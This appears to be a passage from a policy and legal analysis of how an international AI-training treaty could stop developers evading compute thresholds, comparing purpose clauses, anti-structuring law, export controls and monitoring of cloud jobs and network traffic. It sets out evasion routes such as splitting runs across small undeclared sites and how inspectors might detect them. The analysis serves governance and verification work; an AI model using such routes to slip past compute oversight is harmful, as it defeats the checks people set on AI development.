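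The limits on training runs might fill this gap, but Articles II and IV of the draft leave unclear whether successive jobs on the same model count as one run. The articles define a training run as any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters. If a developer performs ten successive jobs of 5 × 10^21 FLOP each, every job is below the monitoring threshold, but the total of 5 × 10^22 FLOP is five times the threshold. A sensible inspector would add the jobs together, but a defence lawyer could argue that each is a separate run. The negotiators could remove the doubt by adding a sentence that counts all training of a model and its descendants together.

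The definition of a cluster may also cover too much. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins for medical research, once combined about 280,000 graphics chips in people's homes and offices. Epoch AI's figure for its peak speed is more than a hundred times that of 16 H100s, though the two figures may refer to different kinds of arithmetic. The volunteers' chips were networked to perform workloads together, and the draft's definition of AI chips includes graphics chips. Read literally, the draft would require the volunteers to move their computers into monitored facilities. The drafters of a treaty on superintelligence probably don't want that, just as the negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention did not have cases like Carol Anne Bond's in mind.

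### Counting computation together

The European Union's AI Act counts the cumulative compute behind a model rather than the number of chips, so the ten successive jobs would clearly be added together. But someone has to decide which computing belongs to which model. The Act's preamble refers to activities "intended" to enhance a model before release, so intention already plays a small part in the law. It helps determine which computing counts toward the total, but not whether anyone may train the model.

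Erben and colleagues propose a more mechanical test. A developer would count any computing that directly changes the final model's parameters or produces training material that depends on the model's current state. Their example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to search for each move and only about 10^11 FLOP to learn from it. Leaving out the search would reduce the total by more than 99 per cent, but the test includes it because the games depended on what the program had learned so far.

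Their study applies the same approach to several other cases. Its recommendations are advice and do not bind the Commission:

| Situation | Recommended count |
|---|---|
| Developer merges several versions of one model | Count the shared training once, then add what was unique to each version |
| Separate models answer together without changing their parameters | Do not add them up |
| Developer builds a new model from several trained ones | Count only the largest |
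| Another model writes reusable training data | Leave it out, although the Act's preamble lists such data |
| Developer abandons an experiment | Leave it out |

Erben and colleagues recommend counting only the largest model in a combination because ten models of 10^25 FLOP each, for example, do not necessarily combine into something as capable as one model of 10^26. But the rule would count all ten as 10^25 FLOP, and they acknowledge that a developer could use it for "hiding" computation. They had no evidence that this would become common and suggest that regulators reconsider the rule if it does.

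Another proposal would let developers leave out minor techniques that together use less than 20 per cent of the total compute, unless the regulator asks about them. A developer whose model used 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP could then report 9.7 × 10^24, just below the European threshold. The margin is reasonable for an honest estimate, since the two usual ways of measuring compute differ by a factor of about 1.4 on average, but a dishonest developer could plan to use it.

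### Staying below the limit after everything is counted

Adding up the compute used in each part of a training run does not help if the total is below the limit. A developer might plan a run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, read the AI Act and reduce it to 9.5 × 10^24. This avoids the duties but is not evasion, because the developer has hidden nothing and broken no rule.

It is also hard to tell from the size of a run why the developer chose it. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) describes an open project that began training a model in August 2026. The model uses 23 billion of its 535 billion parameters for each token, and the team plans to train it on 18 trillion tokens, which would take about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. That is two and a half times the level of the MIRI ban but only a quarter of the European threshold. The team is documenting the run in public, and nothing suggests that the AI Act influenced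 its size, but a company that chose the same size to avoid European duties would report the same amount of compute.

Nvidia has shown how precisely a company can design a product to stay below a limit. In October 2022, the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. The main rule applied to chips that reached both a limit on processing power and a limit on the speed at which they exchange data with other chips. The speed limit was 600 gigabytes per second, exactly the speed of Nvidia's A100. Within weeks, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, essentially the same chip with its connections slowed to 400 gigabytes per second. It later made a similar version of the H100, called the H800.

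Nvidia sold these chips legally and openly. The Chinese company DeepSeek used a cluster of 2,048 H800s to train its V3 model, according to Erben and colleagues. Scher and colleagues estimate that the training took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, three times the threshold in the MIRI ban.

The US government responded in October 2023 by dropping the limit on connection speed, so that processing power alone could bring a chip under the controls. It also added a measure of processing power relative to the chip's area, partly to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips. The A800 and H800 now needed licences. Nvidia then designed the H20, which was below the new limits. It has about 15 per cent of the H100's processing power but more memory.

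Nvidia had not split up or concealed anything with the A800, so a better count would not have stopped it. The government could have written a rule against designing chips to avoid the controls, but it would then have had to separate evasion from compliance. A company that makes a weaker product because the law forbids the stronger one is doing roughly what export limits require. The government's problem was that the weaker product was still too good, and it responded by changing what the controls measured. The change took a year, during which Chinese companies could buy the chips.

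### Better models below the same limit

Models trained below a threshold also improve when nobody is trying to evade it, because better methods and data reduce the compute needed for a given ability. In explaining its thresholds, MIRI cites a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the compute needed falls about threefold a year, but adds that newer data seem to show a much faster trend. Rahman's May 2026 paper still uses the threefold figure, which may therefore be too low.

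Even at that rate, in two years a run of 10^24 FLOP could do what takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP today. Scher and colleagues chose a ban below the level of the strongest models partly to allow for this, since an agreement would take time to come into force. Individual teams can also make large gains. Hall reports that a new model design gave the Marin team a 3.6-fold speedup in practice over its earlier design, in a run of about 10^23 FLOP. This result doesn't measure progress across the whole field, but the run used only about a tenth of the compute at the MIRI ban level.

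These gains differ from structuring, though the two are easy to confuse because both result in a powerful model below the threshold. A researcher who finds a better method has not split a run, disguised it or reduced its size to avoid a rule. Counting the computation more carefully would give the same total, and a ban on evasion would not apply.

The MIRI draft restricts research into better training methods and allows runs above 10^22 FLOP to use only techniques on an approved list. It also lets the head of the agreement's technical body lower the thresholds immediately, for 30 days, if waiting would create a security risk. Rahman assumes, after corresponding with Scher and colleagues, that efficiency would still grow by about 50 per cent a year under the agreement. At that rate, a tenfold improvement would take almost six years instead of about two.

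Developers need no permission to train below 10^22 FLOP, and the list of approved techniques does not apply there. Anyone who ignored the research restrictions could test new methods at that scale without reporting a run. Small experiments can reveal a lot about large ones. Hall says the Marin team can use results from smaller models to predict the performance of models 300 times larger to within 0.2 per cent.

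## What a purpose clause for AI training could say

Adding up computation across runs can deal with a split training run, but not with a more efficient training method that needs less computation. A purpose clause might deal with both, because a ban on an aim applies however a developer pursues it. Drafters have at least four options. They could ban a result, ban all training outside a list of permitted purposes, ban arrangements made to escape a limit, or let a regulator apply the limit to cases below it. The last option is not strictly a purpose clause, since it depends on what a model can do rather than on anyone's intent, but it is an obvious way to cover cases below a threshold.

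Two imaginary projects can test the wording. Both use sites with 15 H100-equivalents, just under the MIRI draft's limit of 16.

In the split run, a company trains one large model at 20 of these sites. It cuts the work into week-long jobs of about 9 × 10^21 FLOP to keep each one below the 10^22 FLOP at which the draft requires a report. After 17 weeks, the company has run 340 jobs totaling about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, ignoring the efficiency lost by splitting. That total is three times the level of the draft's ban.

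In the small run, a laboratory trains a model at one site in one week, also with 9 × 10^21 FLOP. Its method needs 1/340 of the usual computation, so its model is as capable as the company's. At the threefold yearly improvement that MIRI cites, the whole field would need more than five years to achieve that gain. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, by itself reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. To a visitor, the laboratory's run would look much like any one of the company's 340 jobs.

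### Banning a result

A ban on a result could read:

> No state shall develop superintelligence, seek to develop it, or allow anyone in its jurisdiction to do so, by any means.

This closely follows Article I of the MIRI draft, which also contains the words "by any means". The draft defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Article I sets no minimum number of chips or operations, so a developer could not defend itself by showing that its sites were small or its method efficient.

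However, neither project produces the forbidden result. With today's methods, 3 × 10^24 FLOP gives a model roughly comparable to DeepSeek's V3, which is far from superintelligence. A ban that applied only to the finished system would come too late, because the drafters fear that nobody could enforce anything against a superintelligence once it existed. The words "seek to develop" make the attempt itself a breach, which makes Article I a purpose clause. They would cover both projects if the developers were working towards superintelligence, but not if they only wanted a better assistant for office workers.

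Article I of the draft includes a further commitment meant to close this gap. Because nobody knows when progress would produce artificial superintelligence (ASI), governments may not permit activities that "materially advance toward ASI as described in this Agreement". This would be a very broad ban without the phrase "as described in this Agreement". A lawyer could argue that the phrase limits the ban to what the later articles describe, and Article IV expressly lets anyone train below 10^22 FLOP without oversight.

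Under Article II(2)(a), if a developer breaks the numeric limits in Article IV without authorisation, the project "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". A hospital group that trained a medical model with 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP without permission would count as seeking superintelligence, and could not rebut the assumption under the clause. Inspectors would not have to argue about motives. This resembles the reasoning about the waterworks with 300 tonnes of chlorine, where the manager's stated purpose did not justify the excess quantity.

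But the waterworks had more chlorine than it needed, whereas the hospital group has exceeded a limit that is the same for everyone. The presumption is that a run over the limit has a forbidden purpose, so it doesn't help with runs below the limit. It applies to the split run only after someone has shown that the jobs belong together, which already establishes that the company broke the ban on large runs. It never applies to the small run. An accuser could still try to prove the laboratory's aim under Article I, but would need other evidence.

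### Permitting only listed purposes

The closest copy of the chemical rule would be:

> No one may train an AI model except for a permitted purpose, and then only by methods and with an amount of computation consistent with that purpose.

The clause would then list exempt purposes, perhaps medical, scientific and industrial applications, safety testing and the upkeep of existing models. As in the Chemical Weapons Convention, prohibition would be the default, and a developer would need to qualify for an exemption.

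Suppose a hospital group wants to train a model to read X-rays. It has two million images, each about 1,000 tokens. If the model has 300 million parameters and trains on every image ten times, the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token gives about 3.6 × 10^19 FLOP. An inspector who found the group using 9 × 10^21 FLOP would see 250 times more computation than the task seems to need. The group might have an explanation, such as failed attempts or a larger model, but it would have to account for nearly all of the computation.

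The company that split its run therefore could not pass its work off as X-ray training, even to an inspector who found only one weekly job at one site. A fixed limit of 10^22 would have allowed the same job. This is an advantage of matching computation to purpose, which should work for most narrow tasks with a known amount of data.

The company would do better to claim a broad purpose, such as an assistant for office workers. A waterworks has no use for a ninth year's supply of chlorine, but the assistant's owner can nearly always use more training, because it tends to make the model better at whatever customers ask for. No amount of computation is clearly too much for such a purpose, so the quantity test has no benchmark.

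Whether the small run is allowed depends on the list of permitted purposes. If the list leaves out research into more efficient training, the laboratory has broken the rule, but so has a student who tries to make a tiny model train faster on a laptop. If the list includes research without qualification, as the chemical treaty's does, the laboratory may continue. The chemical treaty can have a broad exemption because making medicines or plastics does not involve poisoning people, whereas building a useful assistant and building a superintelligence both involve increasing a model's general ability.

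Purpose already matters in the MIRI draft's training rules, but as grounds for allowing a run rather than prohibiting it. Article IV(4) allows supervised runs above 10^24 FLOP for activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. A bad purpose does not make Article IV apply to a run below the limit. An earlier version, *Article IV* on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, required a two-thirds vote of the agreement's council for such exceptions. The revised text leaves them to the head of the technical body, subject to a veto by the United States or China.

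### The nearest existing proposals

Nobody appears to have proposed the general purpose criterion itself for AI, although several authors have drawn other lessons from the chemical treaty. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) takes the treaty as a model for combining transparency, verification and enforcement where people can easily hide harmful work. It describes chemical weapons as not dual-use, unlike the ingredients and equipment. This is true only because the treaty defines a weapon by its purpose, since a chemical such as chlorine is highly dual-use. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) describes the exemption from the ban as covering "limited uses such as medical or research purposes". That description fits the chemicals on Schedule 1, but the general exemption covers entire industries. Both papers make the treaty sound more like a ban on particular substances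 than it is.

The closest thing to the criterion comes from Gupta and Reddie (2026), two researchers at the University of California, Berkeley. In *The LLM Mirage*, they argue that American policy has confused danger with computing power. They give two examples that no compute threshold would cover: Ukraine's army uses models with only millions of parameters on modest hardware, and someone has assembled a set of images, called Zhousidun, for training models to find the radars and missile components on American and allied destroyers.

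They propose a definition of "AI weaponization" that does not depend on the amount of computation. It covers the "intentional employment or objective immediate capability" of an AI system to harm people physically or psychologically, to damage computer systems, or to let a smaller force neutralise a larger one. A system that makes any of these substantially easier also counts. A crop-monitoring model that would need substantial retraining to find military targets does not count.

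Because of the "or" in Gupta and Reddie's definition, a system that can design new pathogens qualifies by its performance alone, whatever its developer intended. Under the chemical treaty, by contrast, chlorine's ability to kill does not make it a weapon without a prohibited purpose. Gupta and Reddie added the performance test because they consider intent hard to prove and insufficient for prevention. Their definition is broader than the treaty's criterion, and it concerns finished systems more than training. It would treat the company's model and the laboratory's model alike, which is sensible given their equal abilities, but officials would have to test a model to find out whether it qualified. Gupta and Reddie also wrote it mainly for American export controls and disclosure rules, not for a treaty that bans training.

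### Banning evasion

An anti-evasion clause ignores what the model is for and asks why the developer arranged the work as it did:

> No one may divide, relocate or disguise training for the purpose of avoiding a limit or duty in this agreement.

The specimen deliberately omits the word "reduce", because a developer who makes a run smaller to comply with the ban has not evaded it.

American law on cash deposits is the obvious precedent. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* makes it a crime to structure a transaction "for the purpose of evading" a bank's duty to report it. It is also a crime to attempt this or to help someone else do it. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten if the offence accompanies another crime or is part of a larger pattern of illegal activity.

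In the leading case, Waldemar Ratzlaf ran up a $160,000 blackjack debt at a casino in Reno, Nevada, in October 1988. A week later he returned with $100,000 in cash. The casino told him it would have to report a cash payment of more than $10,000 but could accept a cashier's cheque, and lent him a limousine and an employee to take him round the local banks. Banks also have to report large cash payments, so Ratzlaf bought several cheques for less than $10,000, each from a different bank. He admitted that he did this to avoid the reports.

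In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court overturned Ratzlaf's conviction by five votes to four. The law then punished only "willful" violations, and the majority held that prosecutors had to prove Ratzlaf knew that splitting the money, known as structuring, was illegal. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote that structuring is "not inevitably nefarious". A shopkeeper might bring $9,500 to the bank twice a week to lower the risk of a tax audit, and someone else might fear that a report would attract burglars. She also cited an old example of a two-cent tax on cheques of $20 or more, which a person could legally avoid by paying a $20 debt with two $10 cheques.

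Congress disagreed and changed the statute that September. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Structuring*, prosecutors now have to prove only that the defendant acted for the purpose of evading the report. Before the change, they had to drop many pending cases because investigators had not collected evidence of what defendants knew about the law.

The broader offence then caught many people like Ginsburg's shopkeeper. After press reports about unfair seizures, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the tax service, examined a sample of structuring investigations. *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws* found that in 91 per cent of the 278 cases where TIGTA could trace the money, the owner had obtained it legally. Congress later amended the U.S. Code so that intent to avoid a report is no longer enough to justify a seizure. The tax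 service may now seize money for structuring only if it came from an illegal source or the owner was hiding another crime.

Since 2017, governments have added a milder purpose clause, called the principal purpose test, to many tax treaties. Suppose a company expects $10 million in dividends from a country that taxes them at 25 per cent. A third country has a treaty that lowers the rate to 5 per cent, so the company sets up a subsidiary there with a postbox and no staff. Routing the dividends through the subsidiary saves the company $2 million. Under the test, the company loses the lower rate if it is reasonable to conclude that getting it was "one of the principal purposes" of the arrangement, unless granting the rate would fit the aims of the treaty.

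Three features of the tax rule would suit AI training:

- It handles mixed motives. A company that spread its training over 20 sites partly to find enough electricity and partly to avoid inspectors would still fail the test.
- Officials need only a reasonable conclusion about the purpose, so they don't have to find a confession.
- The penalty is the loss of the advantage. For a split run, this would mean counting all 340 jobs as one, which is a mild result for an honest developer and a serious one for a developer over the limit.

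European competition law already treats splitting in a similar way. The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) imposes duties on "gatekeepers", very large online platforms identified partly by thresholds such as 45 million monthly users in the Union. Article 13, which appears in Prighter's *Practices of Gatekeepers that limit contestability or are unfair*, prohibits a company from acting to "segment, divide, subdivide, fragment or split" its services to get around these thresholds. The European Commission can still designate a company that does this as a gatekeeper, and it can demand information when it suspects such splitting.

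Article V(3) of the MIRI draft bars governments from breaking up, concealing or reassigning chips to evade the duty to declare them, or to take a cluster outside the draft's definition of a covered chip cluster. This wording works best against someone who already has a cluster. A company that orders 300 chips and has 15 delivered to each of 20 sites can say that it never broke anything up, though the definition would still cover the sites if they worked together over a network.

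The same clause may cover harmless conduct. Suppose a university with 24 H100s gives half of them to another university, so that both can keep simulating proteins without moving their chips to a monitored facility. The universities have reassigned chips to escape the definition, although neither trains anything. The exception in the tax rule would help here, since the agreement's aims do not require anyone to monitor protein simulations.

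Article VIII(1)(b) applies a similar idea to research by restricting work on training methods "specifically optimized to evade the computational thresholds". The wording resembles the chemical treaty's rule on munitions "specifically designed" to release poison. A gas shell's purpose is clear from its construction, but a training method that halves the computation is the same whether its inventor wanted to avoid a threshold or cut an electricity bill. The wording should still work for methods whose only plausible purpose is evasion, such as disguising training as answering users' questions.

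Article VIII also has a provision against splitting work between countries. Governments may not fund, host, supervise or otherwise assist prohibited research, wherever it takes place. Scher and colleagues give the example of a company in one country whose employee in a second country operates chips in a third. Each of the three governments would have to stop the part in its own country.

A ban on evasion fits the split run very well, because nobody is likely to choose 340 jobs of just under 10^22 FLOP for technical reasons. It does not cover the small run, which needed only one week and 15 chips, because the laboratory divided and disguised nothing. Article VIII(1)(a) of the draft is more useful in that case. It restricts research that would "dramatically reduce the computational resources" needed for general-purpose systems, whatever the researcher's motive. The laboratory would have broken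 the agreement by developing its method if the technical body had classed such research as prohibited, not just subject to monitoring.

### Designating cases below the number

A regulator's power to go below the threshold could read:

> The technical body may apply any limit or duty in this agreement to a model or training run below the numerical thresholds if its capabilities are equivalent to those of models above them.

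The European Commission has this power under Article 51 of the AI Act. Annex XIII lists the criteria it must consider, which include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data, the computation used, the results of capability tests and the number of users. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access to it. A company can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months.

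The company's finished model would get the same test results whether the company had trained it in one job or in 340, and the laboratory's model would do equally well. The Commission could therefore designate both without proving a motive or counting the training jobs.

The Commission has used a comparable power under the Digital Markets Act to designate iPadOS, Apple's tablet operating system, as a gatekeeper service, although it fell below some of the numerical thresholds. The International Center for Law & Economics, an American think tank, complains that the Commission can rely on qualitative evidence to bring a company under the rules, while the same sort of evidence may not be enough to get a company out of them. The complaint has some merit, and a company planning an expensive training run would want to know beforehand which evidence counts.

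Timing is a bigger problem for a training ban. European designation can still work if it comes late, because the duties that follow, such as testing and incident reporting, continue throughout a model's life. Under a ban, the regulator would learn how capable the small run's model was only after the laboratory had finished it and could copy it onto a disk. The regulator could forbid the next run that used the same method, but it could hardly punish a laboratory for a run that was lawful when it began.

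The MIRI draft gives no one a clear power to single out a run below 10^22 FLOP. Its technical body may pause a run or a "class of training runs" if monitoring reveals worrying abilities, but this provision is among the rules for larger, monitored runs. In an emergency, the head of the body can lower the thresholds for everyone, but covering the small run would require a monitoring threshold below 9 × 10^21 FLOP, which would also cover every ordinary project of that size. A power to designate methods could target a single method instead. But under the draft's voting rules, either the United States or China could veto its use, and each would be tempted to protect its own laboratories.

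An older draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), leaves the matter to national governments. They may regulate systems below the treaty's thresholds and may use other criteria, such as test results or dangerous capabilities. A government that saw the danger in the laboratory's method could act at once, but the laboratory could move to a country whose government had not seen it.

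| Clause | Split run | Small run | What an accuser must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on a result | Covered if the company sought superintelligence | Covered if the laboratory sought superintelligence | The developer's aim, or the finished system |
| List of permitted purposes | Covered if the stated purpose is narrow; doubtful for a general assistant | Covered if the list excludes research into efficient training | A purpose off the list, or a poor fit with the stated purpose |
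| Ban on evasion | Covered | Not covered | That the developer arranged the work to avoid a limit |
| Designation by a regulator | Covered once the regulator knows the model's abilities | Covered once the regulator knows the model's abilities | What the model can do |

### Developers who mean well

A clause that banned only training for hostile purposes would exempt almost every developer that MIRI worries about. Someone who keeps nerve agent for an attack intends to poison people, but a developer may build a dangerous AI system while sincerely hoping to cure diseases or make office work easier. Scher and colleagues quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, calling superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". His company has continued to develop advanced AI, and that work could be dangerous even if his intentions are good.

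Drafters can partly solve this by making the type of system the forbidden aim, as Article I of the MIRI draft does. A company that sought superintelligence to cure cancer would then still have a forbidden aim. The chemical treaty offers some support for this, because nerve gas that a police force stocks to capture prisoners is a chemical weapon even if the police sincerely intend only that use. But chemists can measure how poisonous a substance is before anyone uses it, whereas Scher and colleagues say nobody can confidently predict what a new AI will be able to do before training it. They would prefer to limit training by capability, but because of this uncertainty they use computation as a substitute.

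A developer might also produce superintelligence without seeking it, and Scher and colleagues want an agreement that would prevent this. They contrast their draft with the treaty protocol on blinding laser weapons, which bans lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness and so does not stop anyone from making such a weapon by accident. A test of purpose alone cannot prevent accidental superintelligence, because it covers only what a developer intends.

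Criminal law deals with dangerous accidents through rules about recklessness and negligence. A similar rule could forbid anyone to start a training run that they know, or ought to know, has a substantial chance of producing a prohibited system. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* suggests that courts could use the amount of training computation to help decide whether a harm was foreseeable. That amount would count against the company in the split run, but it could mislead the court in the small run, because 9 × 10^21 FLOP looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know about the new method. The laboratory's own early experiments would be better evidence of what it should have expected.

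The analogy with chemical weapons is much closer when the AI system is itself a tool for attack. A developer who trains a model on pictures of destroyers' radars, or to design new nerve agents, is doing something more specific than making a generally better model. Like a laboratory with a sample of sarin, the developer may have a defensive reason, and inspectors could ask whether the data and the computation fit that reason. An agreement against such systems could borrow the chemical clause with few changes. The clause could not be carried over so easily to an agreement against superintelligence, because the training that agreement most needs to stop may have the same immediate purpose as training it is meant to allow.

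### Fixed numbers or purposes

Scher and colleagues chose numerical caps partly to avoid "disputes that would otherwise hinge on differing interpretations of qualitative language". They cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited US and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, and the naval treaty of 1922, which limited the size of warships. The two sides in such an agreement distrust each other. If the United States accused China of training for a forbidden purpose, China could claim a different purpose and the argument might never end, whereas an accusation that China had used 2 × 10^24 FLOP would at least be about a fact.

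Numerical thresholds also give fair warning of what a rule covers. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, compares a speed limit of 55 miles per hour with an instruction to drive safely. The limit is easier to obey and enforce, even though some driving below 55 is dangerous and some above it is safe. A developer about to spend millions on a training run has a similar interest in knowing beforehand whether a rule will apply.

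But the article is mainly about how such rules fail. Legislators often regulate something easy to measure because they cannot directly measure what they care about, and the measure can become less accurate over time. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of supercomputers, which it defined by their speed in millions of theoretical operations per second. As ordinary computers improved, the government repeatedly raised the threshold, from 195 in 1991 to 85,000 by the end of 2000. By then buyers could link large numbers of cheaper, unrestricted computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers. The speed limits no longer served their purpose, but they stayed in force until 2006.

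A treaty without a numerical threshold can fail in the same way. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to place nuclear weapons "in orbit around the Earth". The Soviet Union then developed a missile that entered an orbital path but came down before completing a full circle, so on a literal reading it was never in orbit. The two countries did not agree on a better-worded ban until 1979. A ban on using space to deliver a nuclear attack would have covered the missile from the start, although it might also have covered ordinary long-range missiles, which pass through space too.

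Broad wording has also failed in the past. The Institute for Law & AI's article describes an American computer crime law that forbids access to a computer "without authorization". Read literally, the law made it a crime to share a password or look at social media at work. Prosecutors brought some cases on that basis before the courts narrowed the law, much as the Supreme Court narrowed the chemical weapons statute in Carol Anne Bond's case.

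Some rules combine the two approaches. President Biden's executive order of 2023 set its reporting threshold at 10^26 operations for most models but at 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. The lower threshold reflected a particular danger, and officials could apply it without asking what the developer intended. The order would not have covered a run of 9 × 10^21 operations, but it shows that thresholds can differ by type of training.

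The article recommends keeping numerical thresholds where regulators need them, reviewing them often, and stating their purpose in the law. Lawyers also call such a statement a purpose clause, but it explains why the law exists rather than prohibiting anyone from acting for a given purpose. The article acknowledges that there is little evidence on how well these statements work. One would probably help with the split run, because a judge who knew why the MIRI draft limits training could easily treat 340 weekly jobs as a single run. But the judge could not find that the laboratory's 9 × 10^21 FLOP exceeded the limit of 10^22, however clearly the drafters had explained that limit.

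## How anyone would prove the purpose of a training run

Before a judge can treat 340 weekly jobs as a single run, someone has to show that they are linked. The MIRI draft already banned training one model across many small undeclared sites, but the owner of one site could deny any link to the others. MIRI acknowledged in April 2026 that "forbidden things aren't necessarily enforceable".

### A limit on memory

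MIRI's remedy was to add a numerical limit on memory. A set of chips now counts as a covered cluster if it exceeds 16 H100s in either speed or memory. For memory, that means more than 1,280 gigabytes (GB) of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory built into AI chips.

Memory matters because each site normally has to hold a full copy of the model it is training. Some chips have far more memory relative to their speed than the H100, and Rahman calculates that a site full of them could have more than three times the memory of 16 H100s and still be just under the speed limit. Under the memory limit, the largest model that fits on an undeclared site falls from about 240 billion parameters to 91 billion. A developer who wants more must either train a small model for much longer than is efficient or spread a larger one over several sites, which have to exchange intermediate results over the internet.

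In April, MIRI said the change would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and require five times as many sites. Rahman's full report, published in May, keeps the fivefold figure but puts the extra cost at roughly 50 per cent for a model of 10^25 FLOP. The May cost figure is better to use because it is more recent and specifies the model's size.

Both figures come from Rahman's simulation. It starts with the number of operations the chips perform and subtracts the losses caused by distance. These losses arise because sites exchange updates only occasionally, they compress what they send, and their copies of the model drift apart between exchanges. The simulation subtracts more if the model is too small to make good use of so much training.

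In one scenario without the memory limit, 34 sites perform about 2.7 × 10^25 operations over two years. Because training across distant sites is less efficient, this is equivalent to 10^25 FLOP in a single data centre. The model is only as good as one from a well-planned run of 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP. A 50 per cent increase would raise the hardware cost from $31 million to about $46 million, which might deter a small company but not a government.

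Rahman fitted the losses to experiments with at most 16 copies of a model and 16 billion parameters, then extrapolated to up to 250 times more copies. The much larger Covenant-72B run did better than the simulation assumed in several respects. Less memory therefore probably makes evasion harder, but the fivefold figure is only an estimate.

The limit also does little against the smallest violations. Rahman's cheapest way to evade MIRI's own ban at 10^24 FLOP needs two sites and $1.6 million of hardware, and neither site has more than 1,280 GB of memory.

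Article I, the draft's broad purpose clause, does not help an inspector at a single small site, where there may be no evidence of the owner's aim or of other sites. The inspector can, however, add up the memory of the chips in the room and compare it with MIRI's limit of 1,280 GB. That limit solves part of the problem of proof, which is a good reason not to rely on a purpose clause alone. But an owner can stay below it as easily as below any other limit, so inspectors still need a way to judge what a small site is for.

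### Does the site fit its stated use?

The types-and-quantities test lets an inspector compare a waterworks' chlorine with the water it treats. Inspectors could compare computing equipment with its stated use in much the same way. Suppose a company has 15 H100s and says it uses them only to run a downloaded model that answers its employees' questions:

| Evidence | Fits the stated use | Needs an explanation |
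|---|---|---|
| Chips and memory | Enough for the busiest hour of the day | Many times more than the employees could use |
| Traffic between machines | Light, since questions and answers are short | Heavy and constant, or regular exchanges with unknown sites |
| Data | Company documents and past questions | Trillions of words of general text |
| Code | Software for running a model | Software for changing a model's parameters |
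| Staff | A few technicians | Specialists in training large models |
| Activity records | Questions account for most of the chips' work | Chips work all night with nobody asking anything |

No single piece of evidence proves much. A company may buy more chips than it needs because it expects to grow, or hire a specialist who then has little to do. A false account is harder to maintain when several pieces of evidence have to be consistent with each other.

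Traffic between machines is the item with the best experimental evidence. During training, copies of a model on different machines keep exchanging updates, whereas a machine answering questions can work almost alone. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, tested this on two connected machines with two AI chips each. Training sent about 1 GB per second between the machines, roughly 100,000 times as much as answering questions, which sent about 10 kilobytes per second. They calculated a similar ratio for DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model.

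The proposed procedure comes close to the chemical rule because it ties the permitted bandwidth to a need the operator has shown. Inspectors would set a default limit of 1 to 10 megabits per second between machines, and an operator whose ordinary work needs more could demonstrate this and negotiate a higher limit.

Some innocent traffic in the tests also looked suspicious. Image generation reached about 700 kilobytes per second, close to the limit of 1 megabyte per second that Sarbakysh and Moskvin chose for their equipment, and loading a model onto the chips before use briefly exceeded that limit. Training designed to communicate less cut the total traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 GB. Sarbakysh and Moskvin concluded that their method could still withstand it, but their prototype had only four chips, far fewer than a data centre, and they describe it as unrealistic in several ways.

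Their method also requires access to the operator's machines to install the monitoring software. Judging a site from its internet connection is much harder. Rahman estimates that sites could jointly train a model of more than 10^25 FLOP using less than 40 megabits per second each, which is below the average upload speed of an American household. Most internet traffic is encrypted, so a monitor would see how much data a site sent and where it went, but not its contents.

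Other tests can be done at declared facilities. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its recent workshop papers describes software that recognises training from a chip's memory use and power consumption, without reading what is on the chip. Another of the papers shows how to reproduce a model's answers exactly on a different machine. An inspector could rerun some of the questions in a company's records and check that the answers match. If the recorded questions accounted for only a tenth of the chips' work, the company would have to explain the rest.

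Most of these tests distinguish training from other work but don't establish why someone is training a model, as a purpose clause requires. If a developer admits to training but says the model is for medicine, inspectors need to see the data and code to check that claim. A large collection of computer programs, for example, would be of little use in training a model to read X-rays. The MIRI draft requires developers to hand over all training code and data for runs above 10^22 FLOP, so inspectors could check the stated purpose of those runs this way, but not of smaller ones.

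### Adding up jobs at cloud companies

Many developers rent their chips, and the companies that own them already keep records. Seferis and Fist propose using these records to find split runs. They make five assumptions:

- Fewer than ten cloud companies can host the largest training runs.
- These companies can record the hardware, running time and network traffic of each job without reading the customer's code or data.
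- They check who their customers are.
- They report large jobs to one another or to a central body.
- Developers want to finish a new frontier model within about 18 months.

Seferis and Fist consider the second assumption largely true already and the fourth only partly true. They expect the main obstacle to the fourth to be political, since governments would have to agree on a common system.

Their method has two parts. The first classifies each job, and the second adds up the jobs that may belong together:

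1. The cloud company asks the customer what the job is. If the customer says it is training, the company records it as training.
2. Otherwise, the company measures the job's total operations, its operations per second and the traffic between its machines. If all three reach set levels, it classifies the job as training. If only one or two do, the job is "potentially training". If none does, the job is not training.
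3. The company gathers a customer's suspect jobs and adds up those that ran one after another.
4. It also adds up jobs that ran at the same time and exchanged more than a set amount of data, and then combinations of successive and simultaneous jobs.
5. If a combined total or speed reaches the limit, it flags the customer for inspection.

The level for a single job has to be far below the legal threshold, or the pieces of a split run would not be counted. Seferis and Fist suggest a level of 10^24 operations for a threshold of 10^26. They set the speed level so that anyone working below it would need three or four years to train a frontier model. They argue that disguising a job as other work does not help, because fake activity can only add to the job's operations and traffic.

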